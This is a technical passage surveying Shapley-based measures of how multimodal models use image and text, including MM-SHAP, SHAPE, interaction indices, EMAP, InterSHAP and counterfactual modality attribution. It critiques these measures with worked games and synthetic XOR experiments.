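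That argument holds for signed values but not for absolute ones. If a token's true value is zero and its estimates are 0.01 and −0.01 equally often, the estimates average zero but their absolute values average 0.01. Noise therefore inflates the absolute values, proportionally most for the weakest inputs. If the noise is similar for all tokens and patches, it pulls T-SHAP towards the text's share of the token count, which the patch sizes keep near 50%.

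*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends MM-SHAP to models that generate text. The method computes a set of Shapley values for each generated token, divides them by the sum of their absolute values, and then computes the modality shares as in MM-SHAP.

### Testing MM-SHAP on small games

Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs of Shapley values because they want to know whether the model uses a token, whichever way it pushes the prediction. As a result, effects that cancel each other still count in full. For example, if an additive model has two words with values of 0.3 and −0.3 and one patch with a value of 0.1, T-SHAP is 0.6/0.7, or 86%, although removing all the text would leave the output unchanged.

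Absolute values also don't satisfy the additivity axiom, which Parcalabescu and Frank cite as the reason one can average the score over a dataset. Suppose two models both have an image value of 0.1, but one has a text value of 0.2 and the other has −0.2. T-SHAP is 67% for both. A model that averages their outputs has a text value of 0, by additivity, so its T-SHAP is 0%. One can still report the average share over a dataset, but it is not a Shapley value.

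Converting Shapley values to shares removes the overall size of the effects. Values of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same shares as 0.001 and 0.001, so a model that barely responds to either modality can look as balanced as one that depends heavily on both. When shares are averaged over examples, an example with tiny effects counts as much as one with large effects.

Adding up token values can also give a different answer from treating each modality as one player. Suppose the output is 1 if the model has one particular word and all three patches of an image, and 0 otherwise. The word and the three patches each receive ¼, so the text's share is 25%. Now suppose the model needs the word and any one of the three patches. This is the glove game with one right glove and three left gloves, where the Shapley value of the right glove's owner is ¾, so the text's share is 75%. With whole modalities as players,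 both games give 50%. The difference depends on how the useful evidence is spread over the tokens and patches, so using similar numbers of each cannot prevent it.

If the game is additive across modalities, the signed Shapley values of a modality's tokens sum to the modality's value as a single player, even if those tokens interact with one another. A difference between the sum and the single-player value therefore indicates cross-modal interaction. The two can still match when the modalities interact. With one word and one patch, for example, they always match because the two calculations are identical.

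Even for whole modalities, an equal split says little about how a model combines them. In each of these games, image and text have a Shapley value of ½:

| | val(none) | val(image) | val(text) | val(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects add | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The top row is the two-player case of the all-or-nothing game that Jackson and colleagues describe, and its output comes entirely from interaction. The middle row has no interaction. In the bottom row the modalities are redundant, so adding one when the other is present changes nothing. The MM-SHAP text share is 50% in all three rows. *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers* (Pârcălăbescu, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, recommends the score for guiding progress towards "true multimodal integration".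 The score can detect a model that relies almost entirely on one modality, but a balanced share does not show that the model integrates the two.

### SHAPE

Hu and colleagues' SHAPE method treats whole modalities as the players and a model's accuracy on a dataset as the payoff. Each modality's score is its Shapley value divided by the accuracy of the complete model. Unlike MM-SHAP, SHAPE keeps the sign of each Shapley value and requires labels. It also reports *cooperation*, which for two modalities is the interaction formula from the worked example, applied to accuracies instead of outputs.

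If one modality is missing, SHAPE replaces it with zeros. If both are missing, it uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because a model's answer to an all-zero input can depend on accidents of training. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the modality scores sum to the model's gain over that guess, divided by its accuracy with all modalities present. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of spoken opinions, always answering "positive" is right 71.04% of the time. One model that used audio and text reached 80.22%, so its two scores sum to about 11.4%.

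Because SHAPE reports cooperation separately, subtracting half of it from each modality's score recovers that modality's main effect. Hu and colleagues applied SHAPE to natural language inference, with the premise and the hypothesis as the two modalities. For a model that processed them jointly from the start, they report scores of 21.34% for the premise and 38.25% for the hypothesis, with cooperation of 42.52%. Subtracting half of the cooperation, 21.26%, leaves a main effect of 0.08% for the premise and 16.99% for the hypothesis. The premise's score is therefore almost entirely its half of the interaction, and the same is true of the weaker modality in nearly all of their results. Since the modality scores already include the interaction, adding the cooperation score to them would count it twice.

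Hu and colleagues compare SHAPE with the perceptual score, an earlier measure by Itai Gat and colleagues of the proportional loss of accuracy when one modality is taken from another, randomly chosen example. They write that the two measures agree when there are only two modalities, but in the same experiment the premise's perceptual score is 42.89%, twice its SHAPE score. Removing either modality from the complete input destroys all of the interaction, so a removal score attributes the whole interaction to each modality, while the Shapley value attributes half to each.

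Cooperation in accuracy also differs from interaction in a model's scores. The additive model described earlier computes "and" by adding two binary inputs and applying a threshold of 1.5, and it is always correct. With either input set to zero, the sum never reaches the threshold, so the model always answers "no". If the four input combinations are equally common, that is right 75% of the time, as is always guessing the most common class. Cooperation is therefore 100 − 75 − 75 + 75 = 25 percentage points, even though the score before the threshold is a plain sum.

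## Theory: interaction indices and their link to the additive projection

A Shapley value adds half of the interaction to a modality's main effect, and the total doesn't show how much came from each. Interaction indices measure the interaction separately. With two modalities, the common indices all reduce to the same formula, and with a suitable reference this formula gives exactly the interaction term that EMAP removes.

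### The second difference

For an image and a text, the formula is the one from the worked example with two modalities:

val(both) − val(image) − val(text) + val(none)

The *second difference* is the effect of adding the image when the text is present, val(both) − val(text), minus its effect when the text is absent, val(image) − val(none). It is positive when the two modalities add more together than they do separately, and negative when they add less, as happens when either one would suffice.

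The second difference subtracts the sum of one diagonal from the sum of the other, which is the diagonal test for additive tables, so it is zero for an additive model with any reference.

### Harsanyi dividends

The *Harsanyi dividend*, named after the economist John Harsanyi, extends this idea to any number of players. It is the part of a coalition's value that no smaller group within the coalition accounts for. The dividend of the empty coalition is val(none), and the dividend of a single player is its main effect. For a larger coalition S, one subtracts the dividends of all the smaller groups it contains from val(S), which works out as

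m(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) val(T)

where the sum runs over all T contained in S, including S itself. With two players, m(both) is the second difference.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, recall two standard facts about dividends. First, dividends are the only way to assign a number to each group of players so that every coalition's value is the sum of the numbers for the groups inside it. Second, if each group's dividend is split equally among its members, a player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

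### Indices for pairs of players

A game with n players has 2ⁿ dividends, too many to read when n is large. Interaction indices summarize them, usually with one number for each pair. They start from the second difference for players i and j when the players in T are already present:

δ_ij(T) = val(T ∪ {i,j}) − val(T ∪ {i}) − val(T ∪ {j}) + val(T)

Guillermo Owen proposed the *Shapley interaction index* for pairs of players in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. For a pair, the index treats i and j as a single player, places that player in a random order with the others, and averages δ_ij(T) over all orders, where T contains whoever comes first. As a formula,

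Shapley interaction index = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × δ_ij(T)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an alternative that keeps i and j separate in the random order. T then contains only the players who come before both of them:

Shapley-Taylor index = (2/n) × Σ_T δ_ij(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

The Shapley-Taylor index gives each single player its main effect, val(i) − val(none). These main effects and the pair terms sum to val(all) − val(none), so the index satisfies a version of the efficiency axiom, unlike the Shapley interaction index.

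With only two players, T must be empty, and the weight is 1 in both formulas. The Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and the dividend then all equal the second difference, which is 0.05 in the earlier example with outputs of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.05.

### A factor of two

Software in the SHAP tradition stores interactions in a matrix with a row and a column for each input. It splits the Shapley interaction index for inputs i and j equally between cells (i,j) and (j,i), which both hold 0.025 in the example. The diagonal cells hold the main effects of 0.4 and 0.6, so each row sums to that input's Shapley value and the whole matrix sums to 1.05.

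*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) counts only one of the interaction's two halves. Using the same four outputs, it reports an interaction of 0.025, or 2.4% of the total, and includes the other 0.025 in the image's main effect, which it gives as 0.425. Counting both halves as interaction doubles its share to 4.8%.

*MultiSHAP* (2025), which scores pairs of image patches and text tokens, also halves the index. But its matrix has patches as rows and tokens as columns, so each pair appears only once. The halving doesn't affect the signs or ranking of the pairs, but one has to double the entries before comparing them with second differences.

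### EMAP's interaction term is a second difference

The value function still needs a rule for missing inputs. Suppose we fill in a missing text or image with every text or image in the dataset, independently of the other modality, and average the outputs. For the true pair t_i and v_i, the four values can then be read off EMAP's table of logits:

- val(both) is the model's logit for the pair, f_ii.
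- val(text) is the mean of row i.
- val(image) is the mean of column i.
- val(none) is the grand mean of all N² cells.

The second difference is therefore

f_ii − (row mean + column mean − grand mean)

The expression in brackets is the EMAP prediction, so the interaction between the two modalities in this game is the model's output minus that prediction. Liang and colleagues write EMAP's cross-modal part in the same form, as the output minus two partial averages plus the overall average.

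The three true pairs from Hessel and Lee's example confirm this:

| Pair | val(both) | val(text) | val(image) | val(none) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, v₁ | −1.3 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.5 |
| t₂, v₂ | 3.0 | 1.63 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| t₃, v₃ | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

These are the diagonal entries of the interaction table computed earlier.

The same number is an average of diagonal tests. The second difference for the first pair is −1.3 − 0.3 − 0.8 + 3.0 = 0.6 with t₂ and v₂ as the reference, and −1.5 with t₃ and v₃. The average over all nine combinations of a reference text and a reference image is −0.5, so using a single reference can reverse the sign of an example's interaction.

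The identity depends on two details of the averaging. First, val(none) must be the average over all pairings. In the version that Fumagalli and colleagues call marginal, val(none) is the average over true pairs only, which is 0.8 here instead of 0.6. This adds 0.2 to every interaction, giving −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4.

The other condition is that the value filled in for one modality must not depend on the value of the other. In the earlier example, the model outputs v and ignores its text, and t and v are always equal in the data. The model has no interaction, but if val(S) is the expected output given the inputs in S, the second difference when both inputs are 1 is 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½. Fumagalli and colleagues find the same problem in a linear model of two correlated features, where the conditional version of val gives an interaction but the marginal version does not.

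### Published links between functional ANOVA and Shapley values

The EMAP identity is a special case of a more general result. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits Wassily Hoeffding and Charles Stone with an explicit formula for the ANOVA terms of independent inputs. This is the dividend formula with expected outputs in place of val. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) likewise interprets the dividends behind SHAP values as ANOVA effects when the features are independent. EMAP meets that condition by pairing every text with every image, so its interaction terms are also the ones that Lengerich and colleagues obtain by "purifying" a model.

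Fumagalli and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require independence. Missing inputs can be filled in with a fixed baseline, from the marginal distribution or from the conditional distribution. In each case, the dividends for an example are the terms of a matching functional decomposition, evaluated at that example. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) cites a related result by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, who showed that each SHAP value function corresponds to exactly one way of decomposing the model. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) starts from the decomposition, using generalized ANOVA terms as dividends and computing Shapley values from them.

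For two modalities, the choice between EMAP and an interaction index matters less than the choice of reference and output. The remaining differences come from how each method summarizes the interaction terms over a dataset.

### InterSHAP

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which expresses interaction as a percentage of a model's behaviour. It treats each modality as one player and requires no labels. For each example, it computes a matrix in which each off-diagonal cell is half the Shapley interaction index for that pair of modalities. Each diagonal cell is a modality's Shapley value minus the sum of the other cells in its row. With two modalities, the diagonal cells are the main effects.

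The *global* score averages each cell over the dataset, takes the absolute value of each average, and divides the off-diagonal total by the total of all cells. For two modalities this is

|mean interaction| / (|mean text effect| + |mean image effect| + |mean interaction|)

where "effect" means main effect. The *local* score takes absolute values within each example, computes the same ratio for that example, and then averages the ratios over the dataset.

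Averaging before taking absolute values lets interactions of opposite sign cancel. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to prevent inflated scores. But suppose the text's main effect is always 0.3, the image's main effect is always 0, and the interaction is 0.2 for half of the examples and −0.2 for the rest. The global score is then 0%, the same as for an additive model, while the local score is 40%.

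### When the main effects cancel

With EMAP's reference, the main effects can cancel too. The text's main effect is its row mean minus the grand mean. Since the row means average to the grand mean, the text's main effects average to zero over the dataset, and so do the image's. If the output is the same for every example, such as the logit of one particular class, the global score becomes

|mean interaction| / (0 + 0 + |mean interaction|)

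This score is 100% for any model whose interactions on the true pairs don't average to zero, however small they are. If they do average to zero, the score is undefined. In the three-pair example, the text effects (−1.00, 1.03 and −0.03) and the image effects (−0.40, 0.47 and −0.07) each sum to zero, and the mean interaction is 0.2, so the score is 100%.

Computing val(none) from only the true pairs doesn't solve the problem. Let d be the mean logit of the true pairs minus the grand mean. Each modality's main effect then averages −d and the interaction averages 2d, so the global score is 50% for any nonzero d and undefined if d is zero.

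Whether this affects InterSHAP's published results depends on which model output they were computed from. In their appendix, Wenderoth and colleagues say they replace missing modalities with those of another training example, repeat this several times and average the results. They use "the highest class probability" as the output, which could mean the highest probability for each altered input or the probability of the class that the model predicts for the complete example.

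Their charts suggest the second meaning. For a two-class model that gives its predicted class an average probability of 0.993, the charts show a starting value of 0.5 when both modalities are missing. The highest probability for each altered input could average 0.5 only if the model were always undecided. For a model with four classes of blood cell, the starting values for the predicted classes are 0.007, 0.513, 0.036 and 0.444, which sum to 1, as the average probabilities of the four classes should.

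The output therefore changes from example to example, which prevents the cancellation. If a model reads the class directly from the text and the two classes are equally common, the text's main effect on the output for a fixed class is ½ in half of the examples and −½ in the rest, but for the predicted class it is always ½. The published InterSHAP scores are therefore not forced to 100% or 50%. The problem can return for a model with a single output, such as a predicted risk, because there is no predicted class to switch to.

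The three-pair example shows how much these conventions matter. A negative logit there predicts the second class, so using the predicted class reverses all the signs for the first pair. The same nine logits then give the following shares of interaction:

| Summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Variance over all nine cells | 34% |
| Global score, fixed class, EMAP's reference | 100% |
| Global score, fixed class, true pairs for val(none) | 50% |
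| Global score, predicted class, EMAP's reference | 36% |
| Local score, EMAP's reference | 43% |

The local score is higher than the variance share partly because it gives each pair's share equal weight. The third pair has the smallest interaction, only 0.2, but its main effects are close to zero, so its interaction share is 67%.

A ratio can also rise without any increase in interaction. *MSCR* (2026) and *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) both propose training methods and cite higher InterSHAP scores as evidence that their models rely more on interactions. The second paper reports a rise from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, and calls its results "strong empirical evidence" of richer interactions. The score would rise by the same amount if the interaction stayed constant and the main effects shrank by 22%.

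Reporting the unscaled terms would distinguish these cases. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the Shapley-Taylor terms for an image and a text relative to generated edits that change the model's prediction. They display percentages but analyze the signed terms, because absolute values hide effects that cancel.

### Three or more modalities

With M modalities, the Shapley interaction index requires the value of all 2^M coalitions, or 8 for three modalities and 1,024 for ten. Each value may be an average over many replacement inputs. Wenderoth and colleagues consider the computation manageable because most models have fewer than ten modalities.

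The indices also no longer agree, which is a more serious difficulty. Three modalities have a three-way dividend as well as three pairwise ones, and an index that reports only pairs has to allocate the three-way dividend to other terms. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), a paper on estimating interaction indices, notes that efficiency and the other Shapley axioms are not enough to determine a unique index. The Shapley-Taylor index adds a rule that a higher-order interaction may contribute only to terms of the highest order reported, here the pairs. It therefore gives each pair a third of the three-way dividend. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half, so the pairs together receive one and a half times the actual amount.

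Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds 1 for each of three inputs present and a further c when all three are present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each input a main effect of 1 and each pair c/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. Subtracting half of each pair's interaction index from the Shapley values, as InterSHAP does, leaves main effects of 1 − c/6. (Their paper prints 1 − c/3, but the terms would not add up to the full output of 3 + c.) If c is 6, these main effects are zero and the InterSHAP score is 100% interaction, although each input adds 1 by itself.

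Two other games show errors in the opposite direction. In one, the output is 1 only if all three modalities are present. In the other, which Dhamdhere and colleagues also discuss, any two modalities are enough. No modality has an effect by itself in either game, so one would expect an interaction share of 100% in both.

| | All three needed | Any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend of each pair | 0 | 1 |
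| Dividend of all three | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index of each pair | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | ½ | 0 |
| Main effect in InterSHAP's matrix | −⅙ | ⅓ |
| InterSHAP | 75% | 0% |

In the second game, a pair's second difference is 1 when the third modality is absent and −1 when it is present, so the pair's Shapley interaction index, which averages the two values, is zero. InterSHAP then gives a score of 0%, as it does for an additive model. With three modalities, a score of 0% therefore does not establish additivity, although Wenderoth and colleagues write that InterSHAP can "conclusively identify the absence of interactions".

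If an output requires all M modalities, as in the first game, InterSHAP gives M / (2(M − 1)), which is 100% for two modalities, 75% for three and 67% for four. In synthetic tests, Wenderoth and colleagues found lower scores with more modalities. They attribute the decline mainly to the data and the trained models but could not rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed.

They suggest trying the Shapley-Taylor index or Faith-Shap instead. *Faith-Shap* (2022) fits main effects and interaction terms to the coalition values by weighted least squares, much as KernelSHAP does for single inputs. With three modalities and no terms above pairs, however, it gives the same main effects and pair values that InterSHAP uses, so its pair terms are also zero in the game where any two modalities suffice.

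The Shapley-Taylor index preserves the link with EMAP. Its main effects are val(i) − val(none), and all its terms sum to val(all) − val(none), so its pair terms must sum to

val(all) − Σ_i val(i) + (M − 1) × val(none)

If missing modalities are averaged independently over the dataset, this total is the model's output minus its EMAP prediction for M modalities. Computing it requires only M + 2 coalition values, so ten modalities need 12 values instead of all 1,024. The individual pair terms still require the intermediate coalitions, and they include a share of every higher-order interaction.

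## Controlled experiments where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance how much of a real image-text model's output comes from interaction between the image and the text. Researchers therefore test these methods on artificial tasks. Because they choose the rule that generates the labels, they can work out what an accurate model has to compute.

### A task that requires multiplication

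Hessel and Lee built a task whose labels depend on the product of "text" and "image" features. For each example, they drew two random vectors of 100 numbers, scaled both to length 1, and set the label to 1 if their dot product was positive and 0 if negative. They discarded pairs with a dot product between −0.25 and 0.25. They then multiplied each vector by a random matrix to produce 2,000 image features from one and 1,000 text features from the other.

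Neither modality helps predict the label by itself. Negating the image vector flips the label, so any given text is equally likely to have either label.

| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Support vector machine with a polynomial kernel | 99.6% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 99.0% | 53.8% |

The linear model is additive, so EMAP leaves its predictions unchanged. The other two models lose all their advantage. The accuracy of random guessing on the 500 test pairs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so none of the results after EMAP is clearly different from chance.

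EMAP passes this check that it removes interactions, but the check is weak. Almost any additive predictions would score about 50% on this task, including ones far from the closest additive fit to the model's own predictions. The check is also a poor test of how mismatched pairs affect EMAP. Two unrelated vectors of this kind rarely have a dot product above 0.25 or below -0.25, so about 99% of the pairs in EMAP's table are of a kind that the training data exclude. Odd model behaviour on those pairs could distort the additive predictions without changing their accuracy.

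### Random logic circuits

In their logic-circuit study, Hessel and Lee tested how often an additive model could replace an interactive one. They gave each modality n binary features and tried to fit yes-or-no functions of all 2n features, with every possible input available for training. Additive models fit 14 of the 16 functions when n is 1, and none of more than five million sampled circuits when n is 3.

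An additive score with a threshold can fit a function if and only if the sets of "yes" images for different texts are nested, each one inside the next. This is because each text has a cutoff, and the answer is "yes" for every image whose contribution to the score is above it. Lowering the cutoff can only add images to the set. XOR can't be fit because each of its two texts has a different image as its only "yes", so neither set contains the other.

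Hessel and Lee give a less obvious example with two features per modality:

(t₂ and not v₂) or (t₁ and t₂ and v₁) or (not t₁ and not v₁ and not v₂)

It can be solved by adding an image score and a text score, even though it looks thoroughly interactive. This works because its four texts accept zero, one, two and three of the four images, and each set contains the one before.

With two features per modality, 6,902 of the 65,536 possible functions, or about 11%, have nested tables and so are additive in this sense. With three, about 276 billion functions are additive, but they make up only about one in 67 million. If the five million sampled circuits were spread evenly over all functions, they would probably include no additive ones.

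Hessel and Lee also tested two approximate fits on 10,000 circuits of each size. One was the EMAP of the target function. The other was AdaBoost, which combines the votes of many decision trees, modified so that each tree used only one modality. Both became less accurate as the number of features grew, while AdaBoost without the restriction always reached 100% accuracy.

A decline like this appears even in tables filled by coin flips. In such a table with N texts and N images, interaction accounts on average for (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the variance. That is 33% with one feature per modality, 60% with two, 78% with three and 88% with four. Hessel and Lee's results show that most functions are not additive. They use this to reject the idea that "most functions of interest" are additive, but the tasks people collect data for are not a random sample of functions.

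### XOR with two modalities

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on a version of XOR with about 100 features per modality. They drew two random bits for each example and used their XOR as the label. Each bit became a vector of noisy numbers, with an average of −0.35 for a 0 and 0.35 for a 1. They then distributed these vectors in different ways:

- In the *synergy* data, each modality contains one bit.
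- In the *uniqueness* data, one modality contains both bits and the other contains noise.
- In the *redundancy* data, both modalities contain both bits.
- In the *random* data, neither modality has any relation to the label.

The uniqueness data are a useful control. The label is still an XOR, so a model has to combine two pieces of evidence, but both are in the same modality. A method that measures cross-modal interaction should therefore detect none.

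When they applied InterSHAP to the exact XOR function instead of a trained model, it gave 0.0% on the uniqueness data and 99.7% on the synergy data. They then trained neural networks that received both modalities together from the first layer:

| Measure | Uniqueness | Synergy | Redundancy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| EMAP gap (F1 points) | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
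| SHAPE cooperation (F1 points) | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |
| PID synergy | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The *EMAP gap* is the fall in the model's F1 score when EMAP removes the interactions. PID is the partial information decomposition of Liang and colleagues, who treat interactions as properties of data rather than of models.

InterSHAP and the EMAP gap both separate uniqueness from synergy, but their scales differ. The largest possible EMAP gap depends on how far the model's accuracy exceeds chance. The gap is 49.1 points for the exact XOR function and 43.5 for the network, mainly because the network is less accurate with its interactions intact. Without interactions, both are close to 50% accurate.

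SHAPE uses a different scale again, because its payoff here is the F1 score averaged over the two classes. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 33%. For XOR, either modality alone scores about 50%, so the formula gives 100 − 50 − 50 + 33 = 33 points. Wenderoth and colleagues report 33.1 for the exact function, which is about the highest score SHAPE can give a perfect XOR. The 16.5 points they report for the network on the uniqueness data are harder to justify, and they attribute this score to how SHAPE fills in missing modalities and sets its baseline.

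The local version of InterSHAP is less exact than the global version. On the XOR function, it gives 1.8% where the global version gives 0.0%, and 96.9% where the global version gives 99.7%. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to errors from replacing modalities, which average out over a dataset but not within one example. These tests each had about 3,000 evaluation examples. On two smaller datasets, with 686 and 138 examples, *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* repeated its InterSHAP analysis with 15 random seeds and found too much sampling variance to compare training methods reliably.

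In a second synthetic dataset, the label depends on whether the sum of features from both modalities exceeds 0.5. InterSHAP gave 15.1% on the version labelled as synergy and about 2.5% when only one modality mattered. Wenderoth and colleagues conclude that this dataset has less synergy than XOR, but that depends heavily on how synergy is defined. A sum with a threshold is an additive score, so a model could solve the task perfectly with no interaction in its logits. Since InterSHAP uses class probabilities here, some of the 15.1% may come from converting logits into probabilities.

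### When both modalities contain the answer

The redundancy data have no single right answer, as Wenderoth and colleagues recognize. The network may use either modality or both. Three hypothetical networks show how wide the range is:

| How the network uses the two bits | InterSHAP | EMAP gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both bits from the first modality | 0% | 0 |
| Reads one bit from each modality | 100% | about 50 points |
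| Compares both copies of each bit | 50% | 0 |

All three would classify every real example correctly. The third network gives one class a probability of 1 if the two modalities agree on both bits, and gives each class ½ otherwise. Replacing one modality with another example's leaves both bits matching in a quarter of cases, so the average probability of the correct class is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625. This average is 1 with both original modalities and 0.5 with neither, so each main effect is 0.125 and the interaction is 0.25, half of the total.

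Removing that interaction leaves a probability of 0.75 for the correct class, so the prediction doesn't change. The trained network shows the same pattern. In Wenderoth and colleagues' chart for the redundancy data, the average probability of the predicted class starts at 0.5. One modality adds 0.27, the other adds 0.03, and interaction adds 0.19. The additive part alone reaches 0.80, which helps explain how interaction can be 38.6% while the gap is only 1.8 points.

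InterSHAP measures how the model's output responds to its inputs, so reversing every label would not change the score. The EMAP gap instead measures how much the interactions improve the model's performance on labelled examples.

The average interaction here is positive, which is also surprising because *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* interprets a negative interaction as a sign of redundancy. The value is probably positive because InterSHAP replaces the missing modality with one from another example, which often contradicts the modality that remains. SHAPE avoids this conflict by using zeros, and its result is −47.1. SHAPE's formula should give a negative value when either modality is sufficient. If each modality alone were perfect, the result would be 100 − 100 − 100 + 33 = −67 points. Wenderoth and colleagues nevertheless count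 SHAPE's negative result as a failure to agree with the other measures.

A method that recovers XOR almost perfectly can still give misleading results when the modalities are correlated, as when a caption repeats what its picture shows. The two bits in the synergy data are independent, so swapping one modality between examples produces a pair that could have occurred naturally. In the redundancy data, a swap usually produces a pair that never occurs, and the measured interaction then depends on how the network handles such pairs.

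The text-only results described earlier suggest that ordinary image-text data often resemble the redundant case. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that this redundancy limits the usual way of testing explanation methods, which is to alter one modality at a time.

Even for redundant data, the right answer can be known from the model's architecture. Wenderoth and colleagues' late-fusion networks have additive logits, so their expected InterSHAP score is zero, and they scored close to that on the redundancy data, at 1.1%. However, their F1 score was only 57.8%, so they had learned little for InterSHAP to attribute.

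### Random labels

On the random data, the network's F1 score was 50.0%, which is chance, yet InterSHAP attributed 57.8% of the network's behaviour to interaction. This is not necessarily an error, because the network's outputs clearly responded to the inputs, even though they had no predictive value. The network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) without early stopping, which gave it time to memorize labels, and it assigned its predicted class an average probability of 79.8% on these data.

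The EMAP gap is close to zero because there was no performance to lose. It would be wrong to conclude from the gap alone that the network was nearly additive, or from InterSHAP alone that combining the modalities was useful. The figure of 57.8% also cannot be checked against the labels, because they do not constrain what the network should compute.

### From two modalities to four

InterSHAP's score on synergy data fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest two reasons. They define XOR for several inputs as "exactly one input is 1", so two 1s rule out a positive label regardless of the other inputs. The networks also learned the task less well, with F1 scores of 79.2% for three modalities and 76.4% for four.

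Applying InterSHAP to the exact rule separates these explanations. Suppose each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and random values replace the missing ones. The average probability of the correct class then depends only on how many modalities are present:

| Modalities present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with three modalities | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 1 | |
| Rule with four modalities | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 1 |

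From these values, a perfect model would score 92% on InterSHAP with three modalities and 87.5% with four. The trained networks score close to this with three modalities but 23 points lower with four, so about two-thirds of the fall from 98% to 64% comes from what the networks learned.

InterSHAP's scores also don't reflect part of the change in the data. Each modality has a small main effect of 0.031 in both versions of the rule. Together these effects account for 20% of the total increase in probability with three modalities and 33% with four, and interaction accounts for the remaining 80% and 67%. InterSHAP's scores are higher than these interaction shares because of how it allocates higher-order interactions to pairs.

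### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

The experiments so far fill in missing inputs with noise or other examples. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić et al.) introduces Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which instead generates a reference for each example by editing it so that it receives a different prediction.

1. Two diffusion models propose edits. These are generative models that learn to restore corrupted data. The image model adds noise to the picture, or to one region of it, and removes the noise again. The text model masks lines or sentences and fills them in.
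2. The classifier scores the edited examples, and the search favours those that make the original prediction less likely. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.
3. CMA accepts an edit if the prediction changes and the new prediction survives several slight reconstructions of the image. It keeps the accepted edits that are closest to the original.
4. Each accepted edit defines a game with two players. The four coalitions combine the original or edited image with the original or edited text, and the payoff is the log odds of the original prediction against all other classes.
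5. The image effect, the text effect and the interaction form a profile with three signed numbers. CMA compares this profile with those of a reference population and flags examples whose profiles are unusual.

If no edit passes the test in step 3, CMA uses the edit that most lowers the score of the original prediction and marks the search as unsuccessful. The whole procedure takes 45 to 71 seconds per example on one graphics card, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it for offline audits.

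Because CMA chooses references that change the prediction, it would find no interaction in XOR, even though XOR is pure interaction. Changing one input of XOR changes the output, but changing both restores it, so every edit CMA accepts alters only one modality. The other modality is then the same in all four coalitions, so its main effect and the interaction are both zero. CMA would attribute the whole output to whichever modality it edited.

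### Classifiers that depend on one modality

Hasić and colleagues tested CMA on classifiers whose dominant modality they knew. They paired images of coloured handwritten digits with short text records containing an independently chosen number. One classifier learned to predict the digit in the image, a second the number in the text, and a third both, with 100 possible combinations. All three used Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open multimodal language model, with a small trained network on top. Their test accuracies were 95.4%, 100% and 95.0%, respectively.

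For the first two classifiers, the table shows the share that each method assigned to the correct modality and how often that modality received the largest share. The results cover 100 examples per classifier.

| Method | Image share, image classifier | Correct | Text share, text classifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
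| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |

Testing two opposite classifiers was important because KernelSHAP attributes more to the image in both cases and MM-SHAP attributes more to the text. KernelSHAP would therefore have looked excellent on the image classifier alone, and MM-SHAP on the text classifier alone. CMA and InterSHAP attribute more to whichever modality the classifier uses.

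Both also report about 6% to 7% interaction, although predicting the labels requires none. This could be a real property of the classifiers, since a large network that processes image and text together may respond slightly to irrelevant input. That is more plausible because two methods with different references agree. SHAPE attributed 87.8% to interaction for the classifier that predicts the digit in the image, which is much harder to accept.

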